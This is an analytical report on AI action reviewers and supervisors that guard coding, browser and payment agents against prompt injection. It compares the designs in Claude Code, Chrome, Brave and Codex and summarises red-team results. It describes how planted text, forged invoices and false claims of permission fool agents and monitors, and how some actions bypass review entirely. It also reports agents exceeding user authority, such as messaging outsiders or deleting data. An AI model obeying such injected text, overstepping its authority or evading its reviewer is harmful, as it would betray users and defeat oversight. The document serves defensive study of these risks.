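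The most direct evidence on failures under attack comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. They had an attacking model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, revising each email up to 15 times until the assistant sent a reply its user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. They then gave the best emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other companies' models. These emails succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

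These rates are close to the conditional figure that the formula needs, which is how often an attack selected because it fooled one model also fools another. They range from slightly above the 60% in the worked example to far above it. The other models were acting as assistants, and a reviewer with a narrower task might have done better. Still, a company that had GPT-5.2 supervise Claude, assuming that models from different developers make independent errors, would have been badly wrong. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, both from OpenAI, also suggests that resistance to attack should take priority over the developer when choosing a supervisor.

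### Reading the same text

Attacks built from odd strings of characters often fail on a different model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails transferred between models much better, presumably because a plausible story doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. If so, two supervisors that read the same document may share more weaknesses than two supervisors from the same company.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this with simulated payments. Four small models each reviewed every payment three times, once each against the invoice email, the company's own supplier record and the supplier's web portal, making twelve reviewers. The attacks forged or planted text in one of these records, or in the note that the paying agent attached to its request. Across all pairs of reviewers, how often an attack fooled both was correlated with whether they read the same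 record (rank correlation 0.698), but not with whether they belonged to the same model family (0.010). In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, no two reviewers of different records both approved the payment.

Part of this result was inevitable, because a forged invoice can't fool a reviewer that never sees it. The more informative finding is that changing the model did little to help the reviewers that did see a forgery. Zanolini gave a sample of the cases to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three agreed on all 1,020 verdicts, so a company would have gained nothing by having all three check the same invoice instead of one. Each model was wrong exactly when the record it read contained swapped payment details.

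Models did differ when the attack planted a claim but left the correct payment details in the record. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, approved 22 of 52 frauds when its reviewers had read a notice that the supplier's account had changed. Opus, Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon approved none. Most of these attacks came from tests on the small models, but Zanolini also had other models write attacks for Opus, and none of the 640 resulting verdicts was an approval. Against this kind of attack, a company that uses a cheap, easily fooled agent could benefit a great deal from having a more resistant model supervise it.

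The experiment also gives a reason for caution about the studies of exam questions, because overlap in errors on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to overlap under attack. Pairs of reviewers that made the same errors on ordinary payments were no more likely to fall for the same attacks (−0.113). However, there were few ordinary errors to compare, and all the payments belonged to one artificial task.

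### Is the permission genuine?

Zanolini's reviewers had to check whether the account number on the payment matched the one in the record. The assistants in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study had to decide whether somebody had really given permission. A supervisor can't determine that by spotting suspicious language, however skilled it is, and this is the hardest weakness for it to avoid.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their impossibility argument with a short proof. Two versions of the printing firm's invoice could be identical, down to the note saying that the finance department has approved the new bank account. In one case finance really has approved it, and in the other a fraudster wrote the note. If the agent has no way to check, it has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p. Its chance of paying the fraudster is p, and its chance of refusing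 the honest supplier is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so an agent that pays the fraudster only 5% of the time must refuse the honest supplier 95% of the time.

Adding a supervisor doesn't solve this if it has only the same information as the agent. Nothing that either of them reads shows whether a payment is genuine, so together they are as likely to approve a fraudulent payment as a genuine one. The supervisor can make approval less likely, but it then blocks more genuine payments. The same is true of a supervisor from another developer.

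*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* proves that no policy can handle such indistinguishable cases when they arise, but it doesn't show that every company will face them. The title rather obscures this condition. A trusted check, such as a signed approval or a call to the supplier on a number already on file, removes the ambiguity. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no set of checks will cover every claim an attacker can invent, and that the problem will grow as agents work with less human supervision. This is a prediction about how companies will use agents. A company can avoid much of the problem if it accepts delays and refuses to let agents act on any unverified approval.

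The two filters that scored close to chance (0.43 and 0.59) on the study's 8,400 emails were given only the emails. The study's email assistants were also given the user's instruction, and some still did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed permission and 50% of those that made no such claim. The false claim made little difference because the model was already exceeding its instructions without it. A version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85% of the emails, respectively.

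Clear limits from the user helped newer models much more. In another test, a colleague's email combined a task within the assistant's authority with a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that messages to outsiders needed the user's own approval, the rates were 12%, 0% and 0%. A supervisor is far more likely to judge consent correctly if the user has stated its limits.

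A record of past requests helped too, which complicates the case for a fresh context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether an agent would carry out a request that went beyond the kind of work a user had delegated in general terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 29.9% of cases with no history, but in only 7% when it could see earlier requests that had stayed within bounds. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro improved less, and still carried out about a quarter of the improper requests. A supervisor that starts with a fresh context avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, but it may lose the history that shows what the user normally allows.

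Anthropic found the same difficulty in the action reviewer for Claude Code, with no attacker involved. It collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger, such as a deletion or an overwrite of shared code, but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. Asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change does not give it permission to overwrite the change's history, nor does approving one risky action cover the next one like it.

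Nine misses are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the reviewer has to judge whether the user consented to an action as well as whether it is dangerous. Anthropic says it has tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and has found no fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. OpenAI's reviewer faces a similar decision, since it may approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. In Anthropic's cases, the misleading evidence of consent came from a user's own loose wording, but an attacker who can put text in front of a supervisor can supply much more convincing false evidence.

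## What should a supervisor be allowed to read?

In Zanolini's payment tests, a forged record could not fool a reviewer that never read it, while changing the model did little to help reviewers that read it. Isolation, the main design for stopping a supervisor from sharing its subordinate's weaknesses, relies on the same reasoning. It keeps untrusted text and the subordinate's own explanations out of the supervisor's context. Removing only the fraudster's email would achieve little if the reviewer then read the agent's summary of it, because the summary would pass on the false story, as Claudius passed customers' stories on to Seymour Cash.

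A reviewer cannot be completely isolated, because it has to read something about an action to judge it. Claude Code, Chrome, Brave and Codex all have such a reviewer, and their makers disagree about what it should read.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, which lets a model approve or block Claude Code's riskier tool calls in place of the user. This reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a general language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) with a long set of instructions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds from it the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its tool calls, and everything the tools return.

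In one of Anthropic's examples, a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored passwords and keys to a web address "for validation". Suppose a user asks the agent to get a project running, and the agent opens this file while looking for instructions. Claude Code allows this without review because opening a file changes nothing. The file's text enters the agent's context and may fool the agent if a scan for injections doesn't put it on its guard. If it does fool the agent, the agent writes that validation is a required step and issues a command to upload the passwords.

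Claude Code holds the command before it runs and sends it to the reviewer. An edit to a file inside the project would have gone ahead without review. The reviewer receives the user's request, the earlier tool call that opened the file, and the upload command, but not the file's text or the agent's remark about validation. It compares the command with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. The user asked for nothing like this, so the reviewer should block the upload. The agent then gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block.

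In this case the reviewer can reach the right answer without knowing about the attack. Anthropic removes tool results mainly to defend the reviewer against prompt injection, because hostile text enters the agent's context through them. It adds that the reviewer rarely needs them, because sending secrets to an outside address, for example, goes against the user's wishes whatever prompted it.

Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that, under this design, a specific request in the user's messages can override most of the blocking rules, but a general one can't. For example, "Force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history. A few rules, including the one against sending private data outside, apply even if the user asks the agent to break them.

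The one deliberate exception to this isolation is CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads with a project. The reviewer reads it too, so that a rule such as "never force push" reaches both the agent and its reviewer. Anthropic doesn't let files inside a project change the reviewer's settings, because a downloaded project could then bring its own permissions. But a downloaded project can also include a CLAUDE.md, so its author may still be able to get some text to the reviewer.

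Anthropic tested two alternatives on its collection of cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When the reviewer also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably. When the reviewer read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. For example, if a user says "delete my test branch" and the agent does so, a reviewer that can't see the request can't tell that the user wanted the deletion.

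Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and nobody was attacking the agents in the test cases. The results support removing the agent's prose, and they fit the finding in *Persuade Me If You Can* that agents often persuade a monitor. They are much weaker evidence that removing tool results stops prompt injection. The argument for that depends mostly on the design, since an injected instruction can't directly influence a reviewer that never receives it.

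### The checkers in Chrome and Brave

Isolation matters even more in a browser, because strangers wrote most of what a browsing agent reads. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's User Alignment Critic. A planner model reads the web page and proposes an action. The critic, a separate model, then checks whether that action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content.

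Suppose the user wants a T-shirt. The planner proposes adding one to the shopping cart, and the critic approves. If hidden text on the page persuaded the planner to open the user's bank account instead, the critic should veto the action because banking has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. The planner would then receive feedback and try another plan, and could hand control back to the user after repeated failures. The design draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern, which separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that has the power to act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) confirms that the critic still analysed only metadata in August 2026.

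Parker says that this design ensures the web cannot poison the critic "directly". An indirect route remains, because the planner has read the page and chooses the action that the metadata describes. How much this matters depends on what counts as metadata, which Parker doesn't spell out. An attacker would have very little room to persuade a critic that sees only the type of action and the name of the site, but much more if the critic sees the full text of a message the planner wants to send. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users that the company's safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks.

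Brave gives its "alignment checker" more to read. The checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the agent's response, but not the raw web page. If it finds that the proposed action doesn't match what the user wanted, the browser warns the user and goes ahead only with explicit permission.

Brave acknowledges that a malicious page can manipulate the agent's response to attack the checker. Auto mode prevents this by withholding the agent's prose from its checker. Brave's checker, in contrast, can read why the agent thinks a click is necessary, which the click alone doesn't show. The user has the final say on anything Brave's checker flags, so a false alarm only interrupts them. If the checker misses a problem, the user gets no warning and so has no special reason to look.

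### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 and gave its reviewer far more to read. Inside its sandbox, the Codex agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without review. Codex sends requests for anything else, such as contacting a website, to the reviewer, which is a second agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The Codex agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

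According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the progress updates the agent shows the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing information with read-only tools, although it rarely does.

OpenAI's code does send tool outputs to the reviewer, and OpenAI has fixed a fault that could remove them. According to a note on an April 2026 change in OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, a long conversation could replace the whole transcript with a placeholder, so the reviewer had to judge a network request without seeing the command that caused it. After the change, the reviewer gets a shortened transcript instead. In OpenAI's example, it includes the user's request to investigate failed uploads,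 the user's permission to retry with network access, the upload command, and the message that the sandbox had blocked it. Auto mode's reviewer would get all of these except the sandbox message.

A change released on 18 November continued in this direction. It reserves part of the reviewer's context for selected results of code the agent has run (Releasebot, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). So the reviewer sees only selected parts of the transcript, including some text from outside.

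The reviewer also keeps a history of its own decisions. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026) describes a fix for a fault in which summarising a long conversation could erase the reviewer's earlier refusals and lead it to reconsider the same actions.

The reviewer also sees the agent's own arguments, though OpenAI has limited how they appear. In March 2026, Cunningham's code change *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* kept the agent's justification inside the structured description of the action and stopped it from also appearing as ordinary text. Labelling the justification this way may help the reviewer treat it as a claim by an interested party. But Ye and colleagues found that models rely largely on style to infer where text comes from, so the label is unlikely to be a complete defence.

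| System | What the reviewer sees | What it can do | What its maker concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages, tool calls, the project's standing instructions and some facts about the environment | Block a tool call and give the agent a reason | It can't always tell where a detail came from, and it sometimes misjudges consent (Anthropic) |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Metadata about the proposed action | Veto the action and send feedback to the planner | It has less context (Parker), and Chrome's safeguards offer no guarantee (Google) |
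| Brave's alignment checker | The developer's instructions, the user's request and the agent's response | Trigger a warning, after which the user decides | A page can manipulate the agent's response to attack the checker (Brave) |
| Codex's Auto-review | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, selected tool calls and outputs, and the request | Approve or deny the request, and look up information | Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands (Trębacz and colleagues) |

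### What a reviewer gains by reading more

A reviewer that sees less is harder to manipulate, but it can't tell where a detail came from. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computer system, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Without the search results, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier or made it up. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the job might belong to somebody else. Blocking it is sensible, but is a false alarm whenever the agent has picked the right job.

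An isolated reviewer has the same difficulty with the printing firm's invoice. It sees an account number but can't tell whether it came from the company's supplier record or from the fraudster's note. A reviewer like the one in Codex might see both sources and notice that they disagree. But it would then also have read the note's assurance that the finance department knows about the change.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much different kinds of information help a reviewer. They built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that understood the situation would block the command in the dangerous version and allow it in the safe one.

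With no reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A reviewer that read only the command reduced this to 44.1%, but it also blocked 52.0% of the safe twins of those tasks. When it read the whole conversation, including shortened tool outputs, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins.

It struggled because the conversation often contained nothing to distinguish a dangerous tool from a safe one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about identical invoices applies here too, because a reviewer with the same information in two cases has to treat them alike. Auto mode, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's own model, blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 3.9% of the safe twins.

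Wu and colleagues then gave the reviewer a different kind of information. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with no network access. Ordinary software records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. The reviewer gets a short report of these effects. If it approves, the changes stay, and if it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot.

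In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, but the command for it also destroyed three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

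When the reviewer read the report and the whole conversation, harm fell to 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. When it read just the report and the command, harm was 1.0% and it blocked no safe twins. The difference in harm is only seven tasks, each run once, which is too little evidence to conclude that the conversation increased harm. But there is no sign that the conversation helped once the reviewer knew what the command would do.

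The tasks may make the user's request look less important than it usually is. The hidden harm always affected a file that the request didn't mention, so a reviewer could suspect any unexplained deletion. In ordinary work, users often ask for files to be deleted, and a reviewer that doesn't know about the request will block the deletion, as Anthropic found with the version of its reviewer that read only tool calls.

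The report also had to describe the command's actual effects. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the code behind it, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the reviewer unsure. OpenAI similarly found that a GPT-5 reviewer of finished code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs.

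Neither experiment included an attacker who adapted to the reviewer, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that text planted in Caper's report could reach its reviewer. The method also works only for actions that software can undo. A company can restore a deleted file from a snapshot, but it can't take back a real payment it sent as a test.

### What isolation leaves open

Even a well-isolated reviewer has to read the action, which may contain words or code that an attacker chose. Anthropic tells its reviewer to judge what a command really does, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the program. The reviewer can do this because the program's text appears in an earlier tool call, but code from elsewhere may never appear in anything it reads. Willison made this objection when auto mode came out. Auto mode's default exceptions let the agent install the software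 packages that a project lists, and an attack through one such package, LiteLLM, had come to light that morning.

Isolation also helps much less against an attacker who changes one detail of the agent's goal than against one who changes the goal itself. A command to upload passwords stands out because the user asked for nothing like it. But the user did ask the agent to pay the printing firm's invoice, so a payment with the right amount and the wrong account number looks legitimate to an isolated reviewer. Auto mode's reviewer would need to know the correct account number to catch the change, and that number may not appear in the user's message or the tool calls.

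Removing everything else also makes the reviewer depend heavily on the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), which measured how much freedom various defences leave an agent, found that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the instruction to make that call appeared in the user's own message. This is mostly by design, since users are entitled to give orders. But people also paste emails and documents into their messages, and a reviewer that treats all of this as the user's words may mistake a stranger's request for the user's permission.

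Finally, a reviewer can't judge an action that never reaches it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the limits of the agent's permission were unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in these tests, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) bypassed the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Agents sometimes used such edits to do what they might otherwise have done with a command. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect and reverse them later, but that helps little if an edit takes effect before anyone looks.

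### Facts from the environment

Software can supply a reviewer with more facts without having it read anything the agent or an outsider wrote. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode, Anthropic responded mainly by using this approach to give the reviewer more information about the environment. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

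Some of this information concerns where data is going. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one may leak it, so Anthropic designed the reviewer to consider the destination. Other information concerns what an action would destroy. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the reviewer now receives a list of the project's current changes, so it no longer has to rely on the agent's assurance that nothing would be lost.

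The check on repositories is less complete than it sounds. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that the reviewer assumes a repository is private unless its address or name suggests otherwise, or the conversation contains evidence that the reviewer can read. If the agent looks up whether the repository is public, the answer is a tool result, so Claude Code normally removes it, even when it is true and useful. The user can solve this by stating in a message whether the repository is public. An organisation can also list its trusted repositories, web domains and sensitive data in the reviewer's settings.

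A company could apply the same idea to its invoice agent. Software could fetch the printing firm's account number from the supplier record and show it to the reviewer beside the proposed payment. The reviewer could then spot the wrong number without reading the fraudster's note or the agent's explanation. If the firm had changed banks, the reviewer would refuse a legitimate payment until somebody verified the change and updated the record. The fraudster's best remaining option would be to get the record changed, so the company would need to control who can edit it at least as carefully as what the reviewer reads.

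## How much do action reviewers reduce successful attacks?

The Trajectory Labs evaluation comes closest to testing an action reviewer directly. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and no reviewer (about 137 of 720) and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review (about 42 of 720), a reduction of roughly 69%.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Auto-review

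Each of the 72 scenarios planted instructions in something the agent would read during a task. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that could have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing fraud or phishing for passwords. In some scenarios the agent's tools returned text, and in others it had to operate a browser from screenshots. More attacks succeeded against OpenAI's models in the browser, according to Anthropic. All the agents used the same basic browser tools, built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic add to their own browser extensions, so people who use those extensions may be safer than the figures suggest.

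If 42 of 137 attacks still succeed, the reviewer's effective miss rate is 31%. This is an estimate because it compares two separate sets of runs, rather than counting how many of the same 137 harmful commands the reviewer approved. If every run were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be about 57% to 78%. The uncertainty is larger than that because Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. The 42 successes could have come from 42 scenarios that worked once each, or from as few as five that worked nearly every time. In the second case, replacing two of those scenarios with harmless ones would cut the measured rate almost in half.

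A third set of runs could separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's by keeping the sandbox and refusing every request to leave it. Attacks could then succeed only through actions inside the sandbox, so they would probably succeed no more often than under Auto-review, which can only add exceptions to the sandbox's rules. There is therefore no reason to expect a reviewer like this one to reduce successful attacks compared with refusing every request, but it does let the agent do more useful work.

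Anthropic commissioned the test and published it in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. However, Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic. It tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. Attacks that fool one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a rival's model, but Anthropic may also have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses when it trained those successors. Attacks tuned against GPT-5.6 Sol itself would presumably succeed more than 19% of the time.

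OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% applies to an older version. The new one could do better or worse.

### Zero successes in 2,160 runs

With auto mode on, none of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against the unguarded models, only 0.09% succeeded on average, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 runs. Anthropic says it made the comparison to illustrate the power of layered defences. But if 0.09% was the true rate and auto mode had no effect, another 2,160 independent runs would still have had about a 14% chance of no successes.

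A result of zero also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The usual way to find an upper limit is to ask how high the true success rate, p, could be while still leaving a 5% chance of no successes in n independent tries:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For one model's 720 runs, the upper limit, p, is 0.42%. But if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, ten runs of a scenario provide little more information than one. Counting each of the 72 scenarios as one independent try raises the upper limit to about 4%.

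Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports another browser test, which ran 110 scenarios ten times each. Without safeguards, 29 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, and they came from only 10 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have come from about 26. Repeated runs can cluster this strongly, so the limit for auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test is probably well above 0.42%, though still a few per cent at most for attacks of the kind tested.

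Real attackers can use other kinds of attack. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about agents' accidents, called Anthropic's results "big claims" and wrote that he wanted to believe them. Zero successful attacks in 72 fixed scenarios doesn't rule out an attack that works most of the time. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a targeted attack that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

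With no reviewer, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol even with one. A company using GPT-5.6 Sol with full access would therefore have prevented more of these attacks by switching to a Claude model than by turning on Auto-review.

A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan supports the same conclusion. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.8% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 6.5% chance against Fable 5 when neither model had special protection against injection. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that competition participants had targeted directly, because the attacks would have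 been tailored to them.

### OpenAI's own figures

Auto-review looks much better in OpenAI's tests. Trębacz and colleagues gave it artificial cases in which an injected instruction had led to a harmful request, and it refused 99.3% of them. If it had refused the same share of the harmful actions behind the 137 successful attacks in the Trajectory Labs test, about one attack would have remained instead of 42.

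Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's 99.3% covers only three kinds of harm: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside address. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure dropped to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. Even a 90.2% refusal rate would have let through only about 13 of the 137 attacks, so the narrower count explains less than half of the gap.

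A larger part may come from actions that never reached the reviewer. OpenAI measured how often Auto-review refuses the harmful requests it receives, while Trajectory Labs measured how often the whole system prevents harm. A successful attack that stays inside the sandbox therefore counts against the system only in Trajectory Labs' test. If the reviewer caught 99.3% of the harmful requests it received, about 41 of the original 137 attacks would have had to do their harm without review for 42 to succeed. At a catch rate of 90.2%, the number would be about 32.

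Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 42 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol reached Auto-review, so the published figures don't show whether OpenAI needs a more careful reviewer or a rule that sends it more actions. Some of the attacks may have bypassed review. In Ji and colleagues' tests of auto mode, a different reviewer with different exemptions, more than a third of the actions that changed something went unreviewed. Browser attacks would be a good place to start checking, since OpenAI's models did worst in the browser and a click on a web page may do harm without any unusual command.

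The attacks also differed. The Trajectory Labs scenarios included financial fraud and phishing, which don't clearly belong to any of OpenAI's three categories. A fraudulent payment can look much more like part of the user's task than a command to upload secrets does. OpenAI also wrote its cases to represent dangerous requests in general, while the 137 successes were attacks that had already succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. If Auto-review shares some of that agent's weaknesses, it will miss more of those attacks than of OpenAI's cases.

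OpenAI also tested dangers other than injection. In one set of artificial cases, the agent was too eager to finish its task and tried to transfer data, weaken security or do something irreversible without permission. Auto-review refused 90.3% of these. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a fixed collection of recorded agent sessions, it caught 96.1%, but OpenAI counted a session as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it. This measure is reasonable when the first refusal would stop the attack, but it overstates the reviewer's protection if the agent has already done harm by then or finds another way after the refusal.

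Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee. When they published the figures in April 2026, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. They found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and what the user wanted, so using one could improve the catch rate without any change to the design.

### Browser attacks on Claude

The browser test in Anthropic's system card tests auto mode better than the Trajectory Labs evaluation does, because some of the agents in it failed often enough for a safeguard to make a visible difference. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, whose agent can operate a browser, using attacks that professional attackers had developed against Opus 4.7. Software checked whether each attack had worked, so no model had to judge the result.

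| Agent | Attack success rate without safeguards | Attack success rate with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% (18 of 110 scenarios) | 0.09% (1 scenario) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10 scenarios) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% (7 scenarios) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2 scenarios) | 0% |

Across the four agents, roughly 120 attacks succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with auto mode, a reduction of about 99%. Chance can't explain this difference, even if outcomes are strongly correlated between runs.

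The action reviewer may not account for the whole reduction in successful attacks, because auto mode also includes probes that scan incoming text and images for planted instructions. Anthropic turned off both the reviewer and the probes for the comparison. In Cowork, the probes always run, so a customer who turns on auto mode adds only the reviewer. The system card doesn't give the success rate with the probes alone.

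In one set of coding tests in the same system card, with no action reviewer, the probes cut the attack success rate from 2.68% to 0.39% for Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 2.05% for Fable 5.1. They helped much less when agents worked from images of a screen. Fable 5's rate fell only from 2.50% to 1.93%, and the rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 didn't change. Browser work combines text with screenshots, so the probes probably stopped some of the attacks in the table and left others for the reviewer. This is a guess, because these tests used different attacks in different settings. Anthropic could settle it by publishing the table's results with the probes alone.

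The model that an attack manipulated is also sometimes different from the one the agent is named after. When another safeguard flags a request as possibly related to hacking or biological weapons, Anthropic passes it to an older Claude model. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came after such a switch, and 20 of those manipulated Opus 4.8. The only successful attack against auto mode also came after a switch to Opus 4.8. These switches, meant to prevent misuse, moved the work to a model that was easier to manipulate, which left the reviewer with more to catch.

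### Apollo's test of the reviewer

Apollo Research tested auto mode's reviewer more directly. It inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, rather than trying to fool an agent, and checked whether the reviewer would block them. The attacks covered a broad range of failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo also used fixed benchmarks and tests that simulate a hostile agent.

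This approach tests the reviewer even when the agent resists every attack, but it can't measure how many successful attacks the reviewer prevents in practice. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against treating the resulting miss rate as the rate on real traffic.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then tested it again on a second set that Anthropic had never seen, to check that it hadn't just learned to recognise the attacks in the first set. On the unseen set, the new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

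The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets combined, but it may have ended slightly higher on the unseen set alone. If the old reviewer missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, the new one would miss 6 of those 12 and about 2 of the other 88, or about 8 in total. That would be a worthwhile improvement on attacks Anthropic couldn't prepare for. However, Apollo prepared both sets, so the unseen set only tests the reviewer on new examples from the same attackers. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the stronger reviewer blocked more harmless actions.

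Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) points out that misses are hard to count because it's not clear when a reviewer should step in. An agent might make a dangerous change to a program, run the program later and publish it later still. A reviewer that blocks the change will often interrupt work that would never have done harm, but one that waits has fewer chances to prevent harm. If the reviewer allows the change but stops the program from running, a test that scores single actions records a miss, while one that scores the whole session records a success. The 7% for auto mode and the 96.1% for Auto-review on MonitoringBench therefore shouldn't be used to rank the two reviewers.

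### The cost in useful work

The published results of the Trajectory Labs evaluation don't include how many legitimate tasks the agents completed, so we can't tell whether either company's agents completed fewer of their users' tasks when fewer attacks succeeded.

In a sample from OpenAI's own staff, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Some of its refusals may have been correct, since people approve many requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues put the effective approval rate at 99.93% when actions that stayed inside the sandbox are included. The evidence for auto mode is less useful. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the reviewer has a real effect, but it doesn't say how many of the refusals were correct.

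Academic researchers more often measure security and usefulness together. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that checks each tool call before it runs. Like auto mode's reviewer, it never reads the outside text. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stripped-down history of earlier calls. It then checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves one of the user's goals, and whether the call's details, such as the recipient of a message, match what the user specified.

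If a call fails a check, the supervisor sends back the reason, the limits on what the agent may do and a reminder of the user's goal. The agent can then revise the call once. The revised call runs without a second check, so the design relies on the agent to follow this feedback.

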